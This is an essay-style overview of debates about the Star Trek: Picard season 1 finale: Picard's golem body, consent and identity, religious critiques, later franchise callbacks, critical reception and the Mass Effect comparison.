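Fans had the same argument over how to list Picard on Memory Alpha, the large *Star Trek* wiki, which briefly had a separate page for "Jean-Luc Picard (Golem)". According to Inverse, this was fairly normal, because fan wikis give separate entries to characters from parallel universes, such as the two versions of Philippa Georgiou in *Star Trek: Discovery*. The page disappeared after a very long debate among the wiki's editors. The wiki's current article on golems describes Picard's consciousness as "transplanted".

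A parallel universe is an odd model for Picard's transfer, since both Georgious exist and have led different lives. The golem begins with Picard's whole life behind him, and nobody else is continuing that life. One page is surely more useful in an encyclopedia of plots, but that doesn't settle whether the Picard who wakes up is the same person.

In a TrekBBS forum thread called *What happened to Picard*, one fan wrote that he saw no reason to consider Picard dead, because he doesn't treasure his friends for their arms, legs or faces. On the Straight Dope message board, another fan thought one could describe the fireside scene as a copy of Picard talking to a copy of Data.

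### Did anyone ask him?

An essayist on the Los Angeles Review of Books blog (2020) focuses less on who wakes up than on what Soong and Jurati did to Picard. Earlier in the season, Picard boards a Borg vessel and relives the trauma of having machinery forced into him. Later, his friends make him wholly artificial without asking him. The essayist thinks the two transformations differ mainly in aesthetics. The Borg are grey, scarred and visibly patched together, while Picard wakes in warm light, sips tea and looks as he always did.

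The essay also treats this as a point about disability. Implants are assistive technology, and in *Star Trek* they mark their wearers as monstrous, while a synth earns acceptance by having a "perfected" human body. The golem is only a partial example because its body is still that of a 94-year-old, though its makers removed the disease.

When a fan wondered whether a former Borg would mind such a body, Chabon replied that Picard might well feel "liberated", because nobody had ever violated this one. That is a plausible guess about Picard's feelings, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. In the crew's defence, the golem was Soong's until Picard collapsed, so there was perhaps nothing to ask Picard about before then. Doctors also treat unconscious patients according to their best guess about what the patients would want. Soong and Jurati guessed correctly that Picard wouldn't want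 to be immortal, as he shows when he asks about it with some alarm. But they also set the length of his life for him, and he tells them he would have liked more time.

The essayist also objects to the finale's praise of death. Data says mortality gives life meaning, and Picard quotes Prospero's lines from *The Tempest* about our little life being "rounded with a sleep". Writing during the first pandemic lockdown, when news stories were praising women of 90 for giving up their ventilators, the essayist asks who benefits when the old die. The series also exempts its own hero, because a show called *Picard* needs him alive. The blogger behind Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2022) likes the finale much more but also dislikes the idea that people must accept an arbitrary date of death to count as human.

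The fixed lifespan seems the hardest part of the golem to justify. Accepting that bodies wear out is different from designing one to stop. Picard would have lost nothing if Soong had asked him before setting the date.

### Religious and conservative critics

In *Star Trek: Picard and Transhumanism* (*Christian Research Journal*, 2020), Robert Velarde calls the new Picard a synthetic copy of the man he once was. He defines transhumanism as the view that people can overcome the limits of body and mind through science and technology. He rejects it because he believes that humans have an immaterial soul, which goes to God at death, so no scan could move it. He also argues that life gets its meaning from God rather than from mortality.

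His second argument, the problem of the two beds, doesn't depend on the soul, so readers who don't share his faith still have to answer it. If technicians copy a mind and leave the original intact, or make several copies, which one is the person? His third argument is weaker. He says that people who believe only in nature contradict themselves by fighting death, since death is natural. But believing that something is natural doesn't commit anyone to leaving it alone. If it did, nobody could consistently take medicine.

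Three years later, a critic in The Federalist (2023), a conservative magazine, complained that the series "reduces the human person to digits" and then treats the mechanism holding Picard's mind as Picard. The article muddles the plot, placing Picard's death in a fight with shape-shifters who don't appear until the third season. But it makes one useful comparison, with the transporter, the machine that takes *Star Trek*'s characters apart and reassembles them elsewhere. Picard had used it for decades, and hardly any viewers worry about whether he survived, though anyone who thinks a person can't survive as a pattern of information should worry from his first trip.

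### What later *Star Trek* did with the golem

Older *Star Trek* mostly presented such transfers as suspect. In the 1966 episode "What Are Little Girls Made Of?", Dr Roger Korby has become cold and calculating after moving his mind into an android. The blogger at Musings interprets the ending to mean that the man his fiancée loved is gone. Picard's transfer does not change him in this way.

The new body has few effects. Chabon had promised not to pretend the transfer never happened, but Goldsman later said that the body would have no bearing on the second season or beyond, as Gizmodo Australia reported. By the third season, the body ages and everyone treats him as the same Picard. His own view is less clear. When his son, Jack, asks how he survived his illness, he answers, "I didn't," as quoted by Memory Alpha. That season also reveals that the supposed disease was really organic Borg technology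 left in his brain. Thieves steal his original corpse to get it. Even in the golem he keeps a faint link to the Borg, so his new body isn't quite as free of them as Chabon suggested.

*Star Trek: Discovery*, set eight centuries later, explains why golems didn't make everyone immortal. In the 2021 episode "Anomaly", Dr Hugh Culber has read about the "Soong Method", which rarely worked after Picard and was eventually abandoned. Culber uses it to make a body for Gray Tal, a young man who has died but whose consciousness survives inside his partner, Adira. Gray helps to design the body and has a mole removed. In the next episode, "Choose to Live", he wakes in the new body and says he feels "whole". Ian Alexander, who plays him, is a trans man, and the blogger at Musings sees the new body as a metaphor for transition. Gray also agrees to the procedure beforehand, giving the consent that the essayist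 found missing on Coppelius.

Data came back in 2023. In "The Bounty", the sixth episode of *Picard*'s third season, the crew find another golem that Soong built before he died. *It's Always Life or Death* (2023), a review of the episode, explains that this golem can age and holds what Data had copied into B4, along with the minds of his brother Lore, his daughter Lal and B4 himself. Data eventually takes control of it. Data could thus have a mortal body, despite Chabon's answer three years earlier, and an android that ages suited Spiner's appearance.

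Some fans thought this spoiled the farewell. *Five Changes I'd Have Made To Star Trek*, on Trekking with Dennis, complains that Data was "as dead as it was possible to be", and at his own request. Metawitches had described a way round this in 2020, in which anyone restored from B4 would be a separate Data who branched off when the original made his copy, with no memory of the simulation or of asking to die. If so, the Data in the golem never asked to die, and his return doesn't break Picard's promise to the Data in the simulation.

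## How did critics and fans receive the finale?

Critics split almost evenly over Part 2. In June 2026, nine of its 17 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes (53%) were favourable. The whole season did much better, with 86% of 252 reviews favourable on the same site and a Metacritic score of 76 out of 100 from 27 critics. But several prominent reviewers covered only the first three episodes, so the season scores are weak evidence of how critics received the ending.

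Viewers seem to have liked the finale more than critics did. By June 2024, IMDb users had given Part 2 an average of 7.6 out of 10, from about 4,900 votes. That isn't directly comparable with the 53% on Rotten Tomatoes, because IMDb averages ratings while Rotten Tomatoes reports the share of reviews that are positive. Most people who rate a tenth episode have also chosen to watch the first nine. The episode's only major award was for its sound effects, from the Motion Picture Sound Editors in 2021.

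### Stewart's speeches and Data's farewell

TechRadar's reviewer gave Part 2 five stars and considered it the most thrilling, emotional and spectacular episode of the series yet, especially praising the scenes between Picard and Data and Riker leading a fleet. Telltale TV's reviewer was just as enthusiastic about the message that life is both a gift and a responsibility.

Den of Geek gave the finale four stars out of five, but with more reservations. Its reviewer found the Romulans underdeveloped and some of the plot confusing, but forgot these problems whenever Stewart made a speech. The reviewer saw *Picard* as a series that "leads with theme", with a hero who embodies that theme.

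DeCandido, reviewing Part 2 for Reactor (then called Tor.com), was delighted that Picard saves the day by talking, a habit other characters had mocked over the previous nine episodes. He compared the ending to "A Taste of Armageddon", an episode of the original 1960s series in which Captain Kirk says that people can admit to being killers and still decide not to kill today. Soji makes that decision at the beacon, and in DeCandido's account Oh does too when she backs down.

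Even critics who disliked the plot tended to like Stewart. Baker-Whitelaw called the speeches the highlight of a mixed episode. Zack Handlen of The A.V. Club was an exception, at least for Part 1, where he found Picard's appeal to the colony "more embarrassing than inspired".

Data's farewell was nearly as popular. Gizmodo Australia disliked much of the episode but thought this was about the best send-off he could have had, and /Film called it "actually-thoughtful fan service". DeCandido objected that Data had already died in 2002 and that his friends had mourned him all season. He thought the scene took up time that could have been used to fix half of the episode's other problems. He was more generous a week later in his overview of the season, *Regrets, I've Had a Few* (2020). There he called a proper exit for Data the season's most important theme, and noted that Data finally speaks a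 line cut from *Nemesis* that would have set up his sacrifice in that film. He still found the digitally altered Data painful to look at.

### Picard's death and return

The sharpest disagreement was over bringing Picard back. Andrew Bloom of The Spool called the episode "an endless series of cheats and narrative shortcuts" and argued that Picard's sacrifice fails for three reasons. His self-sacrifice had hardly been a theme until the week before. He doesn't really give his life for Soji, because a brain disease kills him at a convenient moment. And the writers reverse his death about ten minutes later, right after Data explains that life is precious because it ends.

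Bloom's second reason is open to dispute. He thought it was a stretch to say that the stress of the battle had made the disease worse, but Gizmodo Australia's reviewer blamed the strain of the flight and saw the death as a literal sacrifice. The third reason is much harder to answer. The same reviewer agreed with it and drew the cynical moral that Data is allowed to die because he was a supporting character, while Picard is too important.

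Scott Snowden (2020), who gave the episode 6.5 out of 10 for Space.com, thought it was mostly good until this point. He admired how the writers built up the machines behind the ring and then shut them out, and he briefly believed they would kill off Picard for good. When they brought him back, Snowden felt they should never have let him die. He also found it absurd to give Picard a new body that kept the frailties of old age.

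The blogger at Trekking with Dennis thought much of the finale's first half was a waste of space but cried through the second. Den of Geek's reviewer also thought the episode improved as it went on, and was glad Picard survived, even if that weakened the fictional world a little. /Film's reviewer didn't object to Picard's resurrection but wanted it to change him more.

DeCandido and Snowden wondered whether Picard would have stayed dead if CBS hadn't renewed the series. Filming ended in September 2019 and CBS ordered the second season the following January, so a late rewrite seems unlikely. But the writers may well have expected a second season all along.

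### Synths too bland to care about

Handlen's review of Part 1 was among the harshest. He enjoyed the giant orchids, which promised something strange, but found the settlement to be the same peaceful society that *Star Trek* had been visiting for thirty years, with flowing clothes, earth tones and yoga. The finale depends on viewers fearing for these people, but he thought the only reason it gave them to do so was their fondness for Data. "I'm generally against murdering people just because they're bland," he wrote, but that didn't make him care what happened to them. He thought Sutra was so obviously a menace from her first scene that her turn to evil had no impact.

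Jammer's Reviews, a long-running fan site, gave Part 1 two stars and worried that the season had staked everything on a single plot. Tor.com's *I noticed a little turbulence* (2020) called the episode good setup for a story only half told. A commenter on Handlen's review objected that he faulted the series for being both too different from old *Star Trek* and too similar to it.

Part 2 did little to address Handlen's criticism. Den of Geek's reviewer liked it far more than Part 1 but still called the colony a "monolithic backdrop" and Soji a blank slate for stronger characters to influence.

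### The rush to the end

Hardly anyone defended the pacing. Bloom counted three minutes each for Seven's fight with Narissa and the plot to bomb the beacon, and complained that Soong and Narek change sides almost instantly. Looking back before the second season, Trekking with Dennis summed up the finale's problems as "rushed" and partly blamed the slow episodes before it for leaving too much plot to the end.

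The GamesRadar+ reviewer expected an epic showdown with the approaching Romulans and was disappointed to get an "implausibly neat bow" instead. DeCandido, who practises martial arts, was pleased that the two fleets never fight, since he believes that anyone who gets into a fight has already lost. Avoiding the battle was also truer to *The Next Generation*, where talking usually resolved conflicts.

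One complaint about the Starfleet fleet was its timing. Bloom called Riker's entrance a *deus ex machina*. DeCandido pointed out that the writers had prepared for it: Riker is still in the reserves in the seventh episode, Picard asks an admiral for a fleet in the eighth, and Picard sends his message from Coppelius in Part 1. But this doesn't answer Snowden's question of how Riker gathered hundreds of ships and arrived about 20 minutes after the Romulans, when La Sirena had taken a Borg shortcut and Starfleet hadn't. Perhaps Starfleet had been assembling the ships since the eighth episode, but Riker mentions only Picard's call for help.

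The other reason was that the ships all look the same. A review of the end of the second season on the blog The Craggus was still joking about copy and paste. Snowden reports, citing TrekCore, that the visual effects supervisor Ante Dekovic said the production had no time for a wider range of ships. The effects team had eight to ten weeks for the episode and finished work on the season only days before the finale came out.

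Chabon answered questions about the loose ends on Instagram, and TrekToday collected his replies. He called Narek's disappearance "a casualty of the editorial process, alas" and said the writers had meant the Federation to take him into custody. The makers also filmed a scene in which former Borg from the Artifact begin to form a community with the synths, but they couldn't find a place for it and decided that its loss didn't matter much. Chabon added that they may have been wrong.

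Chabon was less forthcoming about Jurati, who leaves on La Sirena without facing any consequences for murdering Maddox. DeCandido had complained about this for a month. Chabon said only that enough time passes before the last scene for her "to hire a lawyer", which suggests that a case against her was at least under way.

None of this explains the end of the synth ban, which drives the plot from the first episode. A character just mentions in passing that the Federation has lifted it. DeCandido considered this the season's biggest failure, and he was right to rank it above Narek's unexplained fate. Viewers can guess that somebody locked Narek up, but they can't tell what persuaded the Federation or what rights the synths now have.

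### Did the writers copy *Mass Effect*?

Many fans thought they had already seen this ending in *Mass Effect*, a science-fiction video game series from BioWare whose first three games came out between 2007 and 2012. Its villains, the Reapers, are enormous machines that return every 50,000 years to destroy advanced organic civilisations. In the first game, the hero, Commander Shepard, receives a vision of an earlier extermination from a beacon left by a vanished people.

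TrekSphere compared the series with the video game Mass Effect. In both, an ancient civilisation leaves a message on an abandoned planet, and the message shows machines exterminating intelligent organic life. A hero and a villain both receive it, but the villain, Saren in the game and Oh in the series, misunderstands its purpose. Jurati's vision makes full sense only after Sutra joins minds with her, and Shepard needs similar help. In a one-year retrospective, Trekking with Dennis also likened the series to Mass Effect 2, in which Shepard recruits a crew one by one and helps each member with a personal mission.

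Handlen wrote of the Admonition that "this is the plot of Mass Effect 3", which isn't quite right. In that game, the intelligence controlling the Reapers explains that created beings always rebel against their creators. It harvests advanced peoples before their machines can wipe out organic life, and considers this preservation. The machine alliance in *Picard* makes a similar prediction but sides with the synthetics. Unlike the Reapers, it also waits to be invited, so Soji can stop the attack by changing her mind, an option Shepard doesn't have in the game.

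Giant Freakin Robot said the writers had "blatantly stolen" the idea and directed doubters to YouTube, where fans had matched the two works shot by shot. Such videos can show a resemblance, but not that anyone in the writers' room knew the games. The writers also had a closer model in Control, from *Star Trek: Discovery*, and Gizmodo Australia noticed that the tentacles looked like those of Control's probe. Narek's campfire story reminded Den of Geek's reviewer of *Battlestar Galactica*.

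TrekSphere concluded that *Picard* was not a rip-off in the strictest sense, and that seems fair. The resemblance is too close for the writers to have been surprised when fans noticed it, but nobody has shown that they copied anything. The resemblance didn't ruin the story for everyone. The blogger at Superior Realities joked that the Reapers were presumably still out there, but found the ending so satisfying that a second season hardly seemed necessary.

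### Was the season too dark?

Some fans objected to the swearing, gruesome deaths and selfish Federation in the previous nine episodes more than to the finale itself. Stephen Kelly argued in *The Guardian* that *Star Trek*'s optimism mattered more than the show's makers seemed to think. He contrasted the season with *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, a 1990s series that told dark but hopeful stories.

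Chabon replied that some fans were upset because the series didn't match their expectations of Picard and his world. He had felt the same way when *The Next Generation* replaced the original series he grew up with, and he thought these fans would come round as he had. He also said he ignored what he called the "toxic fandom". He defended the deaths of Hugh and of Icheb, another former Borg, by saying that each served a character's story. This doesn't answer Kelly's complaint about hope, because a story can be hopeless even if the deaths in it are meaningful.

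The media scholar Djoymi Baker offers a better defence in *Return and Renewal*, a conversation with Roberta Pearson. She says the whole season builds toward the last episode, where Picard finds his way back. Gizmodo Australia's reviewer objected to that return because, after a season about whether Picard's belief in his own legend was hurting the people around him, the finale gave him a ship, an adoring crew and the Federation's approval. The show therefore drew complaints about both a season that was too bleak and an ending that was too comfortable.

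### Later opinions and the debate about AI

Chabon's prediction has partly come true. In 2023 DeCandido wrote for Reactor that he had come to think of the first two seasons as awful, "and they really aren't", although he still called the second a disaster. After the third season, Inverse described the first as a bold story about the rights of sentient AI. Trekking with Dennis still found the finale disappointing and considered Data's storyline one of its few redeeming features.

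There is little evidence that the story has affected debate about real AI. A 2022 review of research on AI rights found *Star Trek* named in 23 items, or 8.5% of those reviewed, but that count covers the whole franchise, including "The Measure of a Man". Some scholars, such as Rosen and Norgard, have written about the finale, but their essays interpret *Star Trek* and don't show that the finale changed anyone's mind about actual machines.
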